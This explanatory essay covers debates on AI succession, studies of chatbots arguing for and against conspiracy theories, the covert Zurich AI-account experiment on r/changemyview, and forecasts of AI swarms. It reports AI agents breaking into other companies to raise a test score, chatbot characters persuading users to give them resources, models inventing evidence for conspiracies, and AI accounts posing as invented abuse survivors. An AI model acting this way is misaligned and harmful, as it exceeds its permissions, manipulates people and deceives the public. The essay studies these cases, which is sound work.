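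Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that someone could write almost the same post about AI safety. He added that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people enjoy believing in AI risk because it gives them a momentous secret. Another reader wondered whether his own near-certainty of disaster was a comfortable belief, since further bad news hardly hurts and failing to prevent the disaster wouldn't be his fault. Kulveit granted that he had similar worries about ideas of doom, and that he should have used more than one example.

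He also remarked that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. This counts against the method, because weakening sound ideas as readily as unsound ones makes people more suspicious without improving their judgement. Critics of the *Bad News* game made the same objection to inoculation.

The discussion under the post also showed how quickly people can turn such an analysis against their opponents. One reader spent an hour turning Kulveit's counterarguments into slogans, ranging from "AI Now is too soon" to "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism", but felt bad about manufacturing ammunition after reading Ngo's comment. Another replied that survival means winning a fight, and fights need ammunition. Someone else pointed out that white nationalists would firmly reject human extinction, at least for their own descendants, and other readers explained at length why this didn't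 count in white nationalism's favor. People who judge an ideology only by how well it keeps successionism out could end up accepting something much worse.

### The arguments for and against

| For succession | Against it |
|---|---|
| Minds matter whatever they are made of. | Then conscious machines deserve good treatment, but so do people. |
| AI might have better lives than ours, and many more of them. | It might have no experiences at all, and the loss of humanity couldn't be undone. |
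| Species have always given way to others. | Plenty of things that have always happened are bad. |
| Humans may destroy themselves, and AI would at least survive. | Hurrying to build AI may be what destroys them. |
| Majorities have been wrong about who counts. | Nobody may decide to end humanity on everyone else's behalf. |

Someone who judges outcomes only by expected good could favour replacing humanity with AI even if the AI would probably not be conscious. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI civilisation would be conscious, in which case its future would contain 100 times as much good as humanity's, and that otherwise it would contain none. If humanity's future counts as 1, replacement has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10, which makes it ten times better than keeping humanity, despite a 90% chance of leaving nobody who can experience anything.

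Patience does better. If people first found out whether the machines were conscious, and stepped aside only if they were, the expected value would be

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9.

A delay of some centuries would use up very little of a future that might last for millions of years. But the case for waiting is narrow. If the chance that a catastrophe wipes out all intelligent life during the delay is more than about 8% (0.9 / 10.9), replacing humanity at once is the better choice. One successionist reader of Kulveit made a similar argument. He expects people to discover some ruinous technology before long, with or without AI, and thinks a powerful AI would at least be good at preserving itself.

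His conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 100, which is a guess. If a conscious AI future were only 10 times as good as ours, patience would be better unless the risk of catastrophe exceeded 47%. The calculation also treats people's lives as something that can be exchanged for a larger total elsewhere, and most opponents of succession reject that whatever the numbers are.

The objection from consent is that most people want their children to inherit the world, so a successor could take over only by force or trickery. Successionists can reply that most slaveholders didn't consent to abolition either. But abolition ended the power of some people over others, whereas a few companies that brought about succession would take everyone else's future without asking. Kulveit adds that extinction would betray all the ancestors who suffered to get us here. This argument is weaker, because our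 ancestors would have objected to many changes we were right to make.

Kulveit's best argument is that successionists defend a distant possibility when critics press them, then treat it as support for whatever AI companies are about to build. Over a million years, humanity might become far wiser and freely decide to hand over to something else, and it is difficult to prove that this would be wrong. To apply this to the coming systems, successionists would have to show that those systems deserve to inherit the world. The agents that broke into other companies in July 2026 to improve a test score are evidence against that. Kulveit also mentions characters on an older version of ChatGPT that persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A system can get much better at persuasion without learning anything about ethics, so people's growing willingness to hand over wouldn't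 show that AI had become worthier.

One critic thought even this conceded too much. He argued that even if human intelligence had a limit and people reached it, most would still not want their descendants to dwindle while AI prospered. He is probably right about what people want, which suggests that timing was not their main objection.

### A new humanism

Kulveit calls for "pro-human ideologies" that will survive further progress in AI, since arguments that rest on what machines can't do will fail one by one. A cruder response has appeared online, where people half-jokingly insult AI with words modelled on racist slurs, such as "clanker". One of Kulveit's readers noted that this defence might outlast arguments about ability because it doesn't deny that machines are clever. But it would also keep people from noticing if a machine ever deserved sympathy.

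Pope Leo, in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, urges people to "remain profoundly human". Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, doubts that this is enough, because humans have always changed. Farming changed our jaws, and new technology may change us much more. She wants a humanism that helps people decide which changes to welcome. She starts from the idea that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

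A successionist could answer that machines may be valuable to themselves, and that slaveholders were valuable to themselves too. So her principle can't justify people doing whatever they like to other minds, but it does give them a reason to refuse to be replaced that doesn't depend on being the cleverest or happiest creatures in the universe. A mother can save her own child from a fire before a stranger's without claiming that her child is worth more, and most people wouldn't ask her to prove that it is.

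## Conspiracy believers in conversation with AI

Kulveit's critics complained that he explained successionism by the comfort it brings and ignored the possibility that people had reasoned their way to it. Psychologists have long explained belief in conspiracy theories in a similar way, usually arguing that believers want the theory to be true, so evidence against it won't change their minds. A conspiracy theory attributes an important event to a secret plot by powerful people, and by some estimates up to half of Americans believe at least one. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether evidence can change believers' minds by having them argue with an AI.

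### Why psychologists expected evidence to fail

People who believe a conspiracy theory can explain away the evidence against it. Someone who thinks that NASA faked the Moon landings expects NASA to deny it, and takes the lack of confessions as a sign that the plotters keep secrets well. This reasoning is partly sound, because if NASA would issue the same denial whether or not it had faked the landings, the denial isn't evidence either way. But the believer can also dismiss every further witness as part of the plot, and then nothing could count against the theory.

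Believers also tend to distrust the officials, scientists and journalists who know most about the subject. Some may resist correction to protect their place in a group that shares the theory, which would be a case of identity-protective cognition. Others may resist it because the theory makes the world seem more predictable or makes them feel unusual.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) suggested a simpler reason why corrections had mostly failed, which is that they didn't address the particular evidence each believer found convincing. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons. A leaflet about how the Twin Towers fell won't persuade a man whose doubts are about a third building that collapsed the same day. Few people could answer every such point,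 but a language model can give a relevant reply to nearly all of them.

### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model was given the participant's reasons and instructed to "very effectively persuade". It and the participant exchanged three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, and the participant rated the statement again. A control group chatted with the same model about a neutral topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

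In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. In both experiments, people who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial belief. In the first, 27% of them, compared with 2% of the control group, ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they now thought the theory more likely false than true. When Costello and colleagues contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, belief had not measurably recovered.

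The conversations also reduced belief in theories that divide Americans politically, by about 11 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and about 12 for theories about Covid-19. Belief fell by only about 6 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, and the margin of error for that estimate almost includes zero. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and the rest misleading, so the model did not need to lie to get these results.

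*Science*, which published the paper, later attached an expression of concern to it. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that problems with the public data made some of the published values hard to reproduce. The researchers say their findings hold up in a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 they added corrected files to the study's public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The correction reduces the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, but the fall in belief is still about 20%. The detailed figures above come from the original version, so some may be slightly off. The same researchers have since replicated the basic result several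 times, though replications by independent teams would be stronger evidence.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Unlike an ordinary opponent, an AI seems neutral, is patient and polite, and writes long answers full of facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which of these features mattered by changing them one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 believers.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
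|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| The AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants hear beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants hear that they are in a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| The statement they rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| They rate the statement before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |
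| The AI persuades without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| **Experiment 2 (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard version | 14.6 |
| One tailored message and no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the ban on facts and arguments made a clear difference. Under that ban, the model still described people's theories as false, but it relied on analogies, stories about mistaken beliefs, and appeals to feeling. It often prompted participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. These conversations averaged less than one specific, checkable claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The ban removed reasoning and sources along with facts, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most.

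The other changes may still have weakened the effect somewhat. Each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. This limit matters most for the version that revealed the AI's aim, because Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning roughly halved a chatbot's influence on political opinions. *Just the Facts* suggests that a reduction that large is unlikely for conspiracy theories, but it lies just inside the margin of error.

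In the second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to just over 100%. Talking back and forth may therefore help a little, but most of the effect came from one good answer to the participant's own reasons. Participants' own explanations were similar. Those who had become less sure mostly credited the facts and the logic, while many who hadn't changed their minds complained that the evidence was thin or the AI was biased.

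Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that the conversation worked somewhat better on people who trusted AI, by about 2 points for each step up a seven-point trust scale. But even people with fairly low trust in AI moved by about 11 points. In another experiment, reported in *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, some of the 955 participants believed they were talking to a human expert, and the conversation still reduced their conspiracy beliefs. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, concludes that the persuasion comes from the arguments, not from who appears to be making them.

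### When there are few facts to offer

If facts are what persuade conspiracy believers, an AI should do badly at changing their minds just after a surprising event, when the theory is new and investigators know little. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this twice in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. The first experiment took place within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and included 472 Americans with conspiratorial views of the event. The second took place within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042.

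In both cases, a conversation with an AI lowered belief by about 7 points more than a conversation about something else did. That is roughly half the usual effect for older theories, but more than one might expect, since almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump. The model made up for the lack of information partly by telling people to wait for better evidence and by asking what would change their minds. A fixed list of 15 facts about the event lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the unrelated conversation did, so addressing the believer's own reasons seems to matter a great deal.

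The model also made mistakes about recent news, wrongly telling participants in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding these conversations did not substantially change the immediate results, but a believer who already suspects a cover-up could reasonably take such a denial as further evidence of one.

If the conversations made people more careful in general, they should also respond differently to the next shocking event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman hiding on Trump's property. Believers who had argued with the AI about the first attempt were less likely than believers who had not to think that the truth about the second incident would stay hidden. But a conversation about Kirk's death had no detectable effect on what people believed about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later. The evidence for a lasting general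 effect is weak.

### How AI compares with expert persuaders

*Just the Facts* suggests that people might do about as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how far people can do this. The team, from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy, then had an AI or a person argue for it by text message.

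The 56 elite debaters in the study included four world champions. They chose which policies to argue about, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Most of them returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
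| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 14 |

None of the people in the main comparison did better than the average AI conversation. Debaters typically took a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. They attribute this to the AI making fewer checkable claims, about 12 in a conversation instead of about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved.

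This appears to conflict with *Just the Facts*, in which halving the length of the replies did no detectable harm. A rough calculation shows that both results could be right. In the British study, going from 37 claims to 12 cost about 4.2 points. If persuasion depends on the logarithm of the number of claims, as the British team's analysis assumes, the cost of going from *n* claims to *m* is about

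4.2 × ln(*n*/*m*) / ln(37/12).

The shorter replies in *Just the Facts* reduced the number of claims only from 26.2 to 17.7, which by this formula would mean a loss of about 1.5 points, too small for that experiment to detect. The figure is only a guide because the two studies covered different topics and counted claims differently, but their results need not conflict.

An advantage that depends on typing speed could be smaller in a spoken conversation. It could also be smaller when the persuader is a friend, since the people in this study were strangers to each other. But the AI also did well outside policy debate. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm with years of experience raising money for the charity.

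Much of the change in opinion was temporary. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. In the 2024 study, belief in conspiracy theories had not risen again after two months. This may be because people often hear about government policy but seldom hear the other side of their conspiracy theory again. The shorter delay may also explain the difference.

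### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

In the British study, people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that the persuader had made things up. If people can't recognise false claims in a conversation, an AI should be able to talk them into a conspiracy theory as well as out of one.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The researchers let the AI invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

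| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3. Standard GPT-4o, true claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 4. Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| 4. Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| 4. Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the average participant moved about equally far whether the AI argued for or against the conspiracy theory. People who were good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones would have accepted the sound ones and rejected most of the others. Only the largest changes of mind showed any sign of this ability. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

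People also liked the misleading AI better. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger, found more new information in them and thought the AI was less adversarial. In the first, their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the misleading kind. They had chosen theories they half believed, so the misleading AI was confirming their judgement rather than questioning it. Trust is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI is misleading, and it can do harm, since people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade for or against a theory. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, while political views made no reliable difference.

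Before participants left, the researchers told those who had talked to the misleading AI that it had probably lied, and a new AI conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. One participant, at first 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, was 99% confident after the misleading conversation and 10% confident after the correction. The reversal is encouraging, but participants heard the correction within minutes, from an AI with access to every false claim, and someone who picks up a theory from a chatbot at home gets no such help.

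### The instruction to use only true claims

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut the share of false claims in its case for the conspiracy from 23% to 6%, and the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. It had little effect on the model's ability to argue against conspiracies, because the claims it used there were already mostly true.

Costello and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's unwillingness to argue for the theory. In about 15% of conversations it did not make the case it had been told to make, and belief fell by 14 points. Their own figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered almost as much. For the overall average to be 4.6, people must have moved by nearly 8 points towards the theory in the other 85% of conversations:

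0.85 × 7.9 − 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.6.

In the conversations in which the model argued for the theory, the effect was 4 points smaller than the standard model's 11.9. This accounts for about 3.4 (0.85 × 4) of the 7.3-point drop in the overall effect. The other 3.9 points came from the conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory.

Those 8 points are troubling because the model produced most of them with true statements. It could mention a real government secret and leave out the ordinary explanation for it. A fact-checker, or a listener who had learned to look for false claims, would find little to object to in each sentence.

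The fourth experiment compared models from four companies with their normal safeguards. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it. The other three models usually complied, and the share of false claims in their arguments ranged from 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but only one of the four companies had done so. Its safeguards also don't make users any harder to mislead when they talk to a different model.

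### What people would pass on

A meme spreads only if people repeat it, so what believers would share matters as well as what they believe. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share each one publicly. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would publicly oppose it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, public support rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini produced no clear change.

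The difference remained when the researchers counted only conversations in which the model had followed its instructions. Arguing against a theory then had about three times as much effect on what people would post as arguing for it did. People seem to need more convincing to repeat a claim in public than to half believe it, perhaps because they would be embarrassed if it turned out to be false. This caution helps defend a community by slowing the spread of an idea even when members have privately accepted it.

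The posts and their audience were imaginary, however. The general public might mock someone for posting about chemtrails, but friends who all believe in them might mock him for posting a retraction, in which case the same concern for reputation would protect the false belief.

### Did AI get past identity protection?

One possible explanation for AI's success against conspiracy theories is that people do protect beliefs that matter to their identity, but AI gets past this protection because a chatbot isn't a neighbour or a political opponent, and nobody else has to know that a believer conceded a point to it. Kahan's rancher might lose customers by publicly admitting that gun control works, but he can record a change of mind on a screen without that risk.

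The other interpretation is that believers were less resistant to evidence than psychologists thought, and had rarely seen good evidence against their own version of a theory. Mercier said that nearly all conspiracy believers have heard the accurate account and rejected it, but they may never have heard an answer to their own reasons for believing the theory.

The experiments mostly support the view that good answers were scarce. If AI succeeded by putting people at ease, calling the exchange a debate or presenting the AI as a human expert should have weakened its effect, but neither noticeably did. Friendly conversation without facts had little effect, and a general list of facts about a recent event had almost none. A tailored message had a large effect even without conversation. People who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory moved about as far as everyone else,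 which fits the view less well because they should have had less to learn. They may have heard mostly poor arguments, or arguments against somebody else's version of the theory.

Believers had lacked evidence they found convincing, but that evidence need not have been true, as the experiments in which AI promoted conspiracies show. Most believers also kept their theory. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, average belief after the standard conversation was still 66 out of 100, and 77% of those who had started above the midpoint did not fall below it. Some of the remaining belief may be due to identity protection, though eight minutes is also a short time to give up a belief held for years.

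All of these experiments also kept the conversation private, with participants answering anonymously in every version, including the debate. If AI gets past identity protection because the conversation is private, the effect would have looked the same throughout, and the researchers could not have detected privacy's role.

### The missing community

The participants were paid volunteers from online survey panels. Those in *Just the Facts* were better educated and less religious than Americans in general. They signed up without knowing that the study was about conspiracy theories, which makes it less likely that only open-minded believers took part. But people whose lives revolve around a theory may not fill in surveys for small payments. Some participants also left when the AI began to argue. In the study of the attempt on Trump's life, 32 people dropped out of the conversation about the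 conspiracy, compared with 3 from the conversation about cats and dogs. The main results held when the researchers assumed that those who left had not changed their minds.

Participants also chose which theory to discuss, which made the conversations realistic but let them pick one they could give up without much loss. A man might offer his doubts about the Kennedy assassination and say nothing about the theory he shares with his closest friends. He might not even consider that one a conspiracy theory. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues chose the subject themselves. Short conversations reduced belief in these theories too, despite their centuries-old ties to religious and ethnic prejudice. This is better evidence about beliefs that mark membership in a group, but the participants still took part alone.

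*Just the Facts* asked participants whether people close to them had said that they agreed with the theory. The answers did not reliably predict how much a participant's belief changed. But the standard conversation reduced belief by 7 points among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, compared with 13 in the whole sample. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction that identity protection would predict, and the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The question was also a weak test, because friends who agree with a theory would not necessarily drop someone who stopped agreeing with it.

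The two-month follow-up in the 2024 study gives some reason to think that participants' friends did not argue them back into their old beliefs. But nobody recorded whether participants had told their friends about the change, and if most did not, their groups had nothing to respond to.

A stronger test would recruit members of a group that meets regularly and treats belief in a theory as part of belonging. Some would talk to the AI privately, and others would know that fellow members would read the conversation. Some months later, researchers would ask all of them what they believed and whether they were still in the group. If belief fell equally in both conditions and members stayed, identity protection would look weak even where it should be strongest. If belief fell only among those who talked privately, or if those who changed their minds left or kept quiet, researchers could learn little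 from the survey results about how such a group defends itself.

Some groups would prevent the experiment. The leaders of Gur forbid their followers any dialogue with AI, and if members obey, the ban blocks good and bad arguments equally well.

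## Covert AI accounts on a debating forum

The people in those experiments had volunteered for research, and most of them knew they were talking to an AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users. The people they tested it on didn't know that they were in a study or that they were arguing with an AI.

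People on the forum state an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta". Volunteer moderators enforce the rules, which forbid undisclosed AI text. The forum is nearly the opposite of a movement like Gur, since its members come to hear the best case against what they believe.

### The invented speakers

The team's unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of AI reply. For the first, the models saw only the post. For the second, they also saw another model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's earlier comments. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A researcher read every comment before it appeared, to make sure it wasn't harmful.

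The team told the models not to lie about facts and real events, but let them make up a persona with past experiences. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Another account described a Hispanic wife, her parents' emigration from El Salvador and the amnesty her father received in 1993. The programmer Simon Willison quotes this comment in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) and points out that none of these people existed.

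After the experiment, Reddit let the moderators release an archive of 1,532 of the comments. (The moderators estimated the total at about 1,700, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783.) Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that the accounts claimed a social, professional or experiential identity in 43% of the archived comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. Only 4% mentioned training or qualifications, so the accounts invoked personal experience far more often than credentials. These percentages are approximate, because a language model classified the comments and the researchers checked its work most thoroughly on a different set of categories.

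### How persuasive the accounts were

The draft reports how often each kind of reply earned a delta.

| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the poster | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

By this measure, the AI with a profile did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters. But the profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, added only about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

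Willison doubts that the comparison with human users measures a difference between machines and people, because the AI could invent any life story that suited its argument, while honest users had only their own. The result might show only that making up experiences helps win arguments. To find out, researchers would need to let a group of humans invent experiences too, or stop the AI from doing so.

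Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, object that the researchers had no controls for trolls, other bots or deleted posts. Some of the posters who awarded deltas may have been AI accounts. The team replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded those that were later deleted. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 70 of the 478 replies earned a delta. Even if no reply to a discarded post had earned one, the overall rate would be about 7% (70 / 1,061), more than twice the human rate. Deletions alone therefore probably don't explain the AI's advantage.

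A delta is also weak evidence of a lasting change of mind. A Retraction Watch reader remarked that forum members may award one for an argument they find compelling without holding the new opinion in the rest of their lives. The researchers could not contact posters months later to check, and in the British study of debaters and AI, most of the persuasion had worn off by then. The draft makes a reasonable case that AI accounts with invented lives were good at earning deltas, but it doesn't show that AI persuades better than an honest person who makes the same effort.

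### The disclosure and what followed

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users. They also complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication, which they feared would encourage others to experiment on the forum.

In its first reply, which the moderators quoted, the university said it had looked into the matter and formally warned the lead researcher. It thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. Two days after the moderators' announcement, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands against the university and the researchers.

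The university then told reporters that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. It also said its ethics committee had advised them beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. This advice, which 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes, was not binding. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. Blonski, a data-protection official, told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was concerned about the profiling of users but first had to establish whether the university or individual researchers were responsible.

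The researchers, who have not given their names publicly, apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. They argued that people who know about an experiment don't behave as they would towards a real manipulator. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. That study was more ethical, but it couldn't have shown whether people in a live discussion would notice an impostor. The researchers were right that warning people would change their behaviour, but this didn't entitle them to decide alone to use this forum. They could have asked the moderators, who had helped other researchers. The moderators told users that they would have declined, but the likelihood of a refusal was a poor reason for the researchers not to ask.

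In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst regards taking part in a study as a service to the researchers, who therefore owe participants an account of even small risks. Logan MacGregor, one of the forum's moderators, felt violated, though he thought the researchers meant well and were right about the danger. He had left most other social media because of its hostility, and he told the Washington Post that he had found on the forum "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas".

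The draft still circulates because Retraction Watch kept a copy, but without a published paper, other researchers can't easily settle the dispute over the human comparison.

### Which defence failed

The forum had three defences. One was a rule against AI text, which relied on someone noticing a violation, but an AI's comment looks much like a person's.

Reddit's own detection did better. Within two weeks, it had hidden the posts of 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts (62%) from other users, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). To judge the filter fairly, we would also need to know how many genuine newcomers it hid by mistake. The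 13 remaining accounts together posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, among some 7,000 from everyone else.

The readers' own judgement failed almost completely. The draft reports that no user suggested AI had written the comments, although some may have had doubts and kept quiet. People use epistemic vigilance to check whether a speaker is competent and honest, but on an anonymous forum they have little to go on besides what the speaker says about herself. Someone who says she survived a rape seems to know the subject from experience and to have no reason to lie, and decent people don't ask her for proof. Other users' votes also gave the accounts more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, which could reassure later readers.

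Alpert and Adams compare this to a new virus entering a community without immunity, because we can ask a person what he wants and assess his motives but can't do this with a program. The comparison is too strong for the forum as a whole, which had rules and a filter that caught most of the accounts. It fits the readers better, because their usual checks were suited to human liars. People have always been able to invent a dead brother or a career in nursing, but most feel some shame about it. One person can also keep up only a few false lives, whereas a language model can produce a plausible one for every argument.

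Another reader of Retraction Watch asked why it should matter who wrote a comment if the words were convincing. It matters little for an argument that anyone can check. An AI's objection to paying physics teachers more than English teachers could be as good as a person's. But when a counsellor describes what she has seen in her patients, her word is the evidence, so an invented counsellor's account provides none. Three-quarters of the archived comments also cited outside sources, and a large supply of facts seems to explain much of AI's persuasiveness elsewhere, so the invented life stories may not be the main reason the comments were persuasive. The draft gives no way to separate the effect of the stories from that of the facts.

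### Ten witnesses with one source

People also judge a claim by how many others support it. The Zurich accounts did little to change how much support a claim appeared to have, because their 1,532 archived comments were spread over 1,515 discussions and the accounts almost never appeared in the same one.

Suppose a woman reads on a local forum that a factory is dumping waste in the river, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that this is true. Then ten accounts report having seen it. The forum is full of gossip, so she assumes that each person would post such a report 90% of the time if the claim were true and 45% of the time if it were false. One report therefore doubles the odds. If the ten people are independent, their reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, raising them from 1:9 to 1,024:9. She should now be about 99% confident.

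If one neighbour wrote all ten posts, they count as a single report, and her confidence should rise only to 18%. If a business rival wrote them and would have done so whether or not they were true, they are not evidence, and her confidence should stay at 10%. If she treats each account as a separate source, she will be almost certain of the claim even when the posts give her no evidence for it.

Knowing about this trick creates a different problem. Suppose she thinks the ten are probably independent, but sees a 1% chance that such a rival controls them all. The ten reports then multiply the odds by

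(0.99 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.01), or about 34.

| What she believes about the ten accounts | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| They are certainly independent | 99% |
| 1% chance that a rival controls them all | 79% |
| 10% chance that a rival controls them all | 31% |
| One neighbour wrote all the posts | 18% |
| A rival certainly controls them all | 10% |

With a 10% suspicion, she concludes that the claim is probably false. If the ten witnesses are honest neighbours, this is a false rejection, even though she reasoned correctly. Fake accounts can therefore discredit real witnesses on a subject the fakes have never mentioned, just because readers know such accounts exist.

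### The forecast of AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues predict that someone will exploit this weakness on a large scale. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. They mainly fear a "synthetic consensus", in which a view seems to have independent supporters in many communities. Because people often adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, some would adopt the view and repeat it, giving it genuine supporters.

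Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money, and that people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying more on established news outlets. As a reason for doubt, they cite research on the fake accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter during the 2016 American election. Researchers found that 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

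The article attributes part of that weakness to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI would remove. But cheaper writing alone doesn't give a campaign more readers, and the Russian accounts mostly failed to reach people who weren't already paying attention to them. On r/changemyview, the Zurich accounts had an audience from the start, because people who ask strangers to argue with them usually read the replies. Forums like that, advice groups and review sites may be more exposed than a national electorate.

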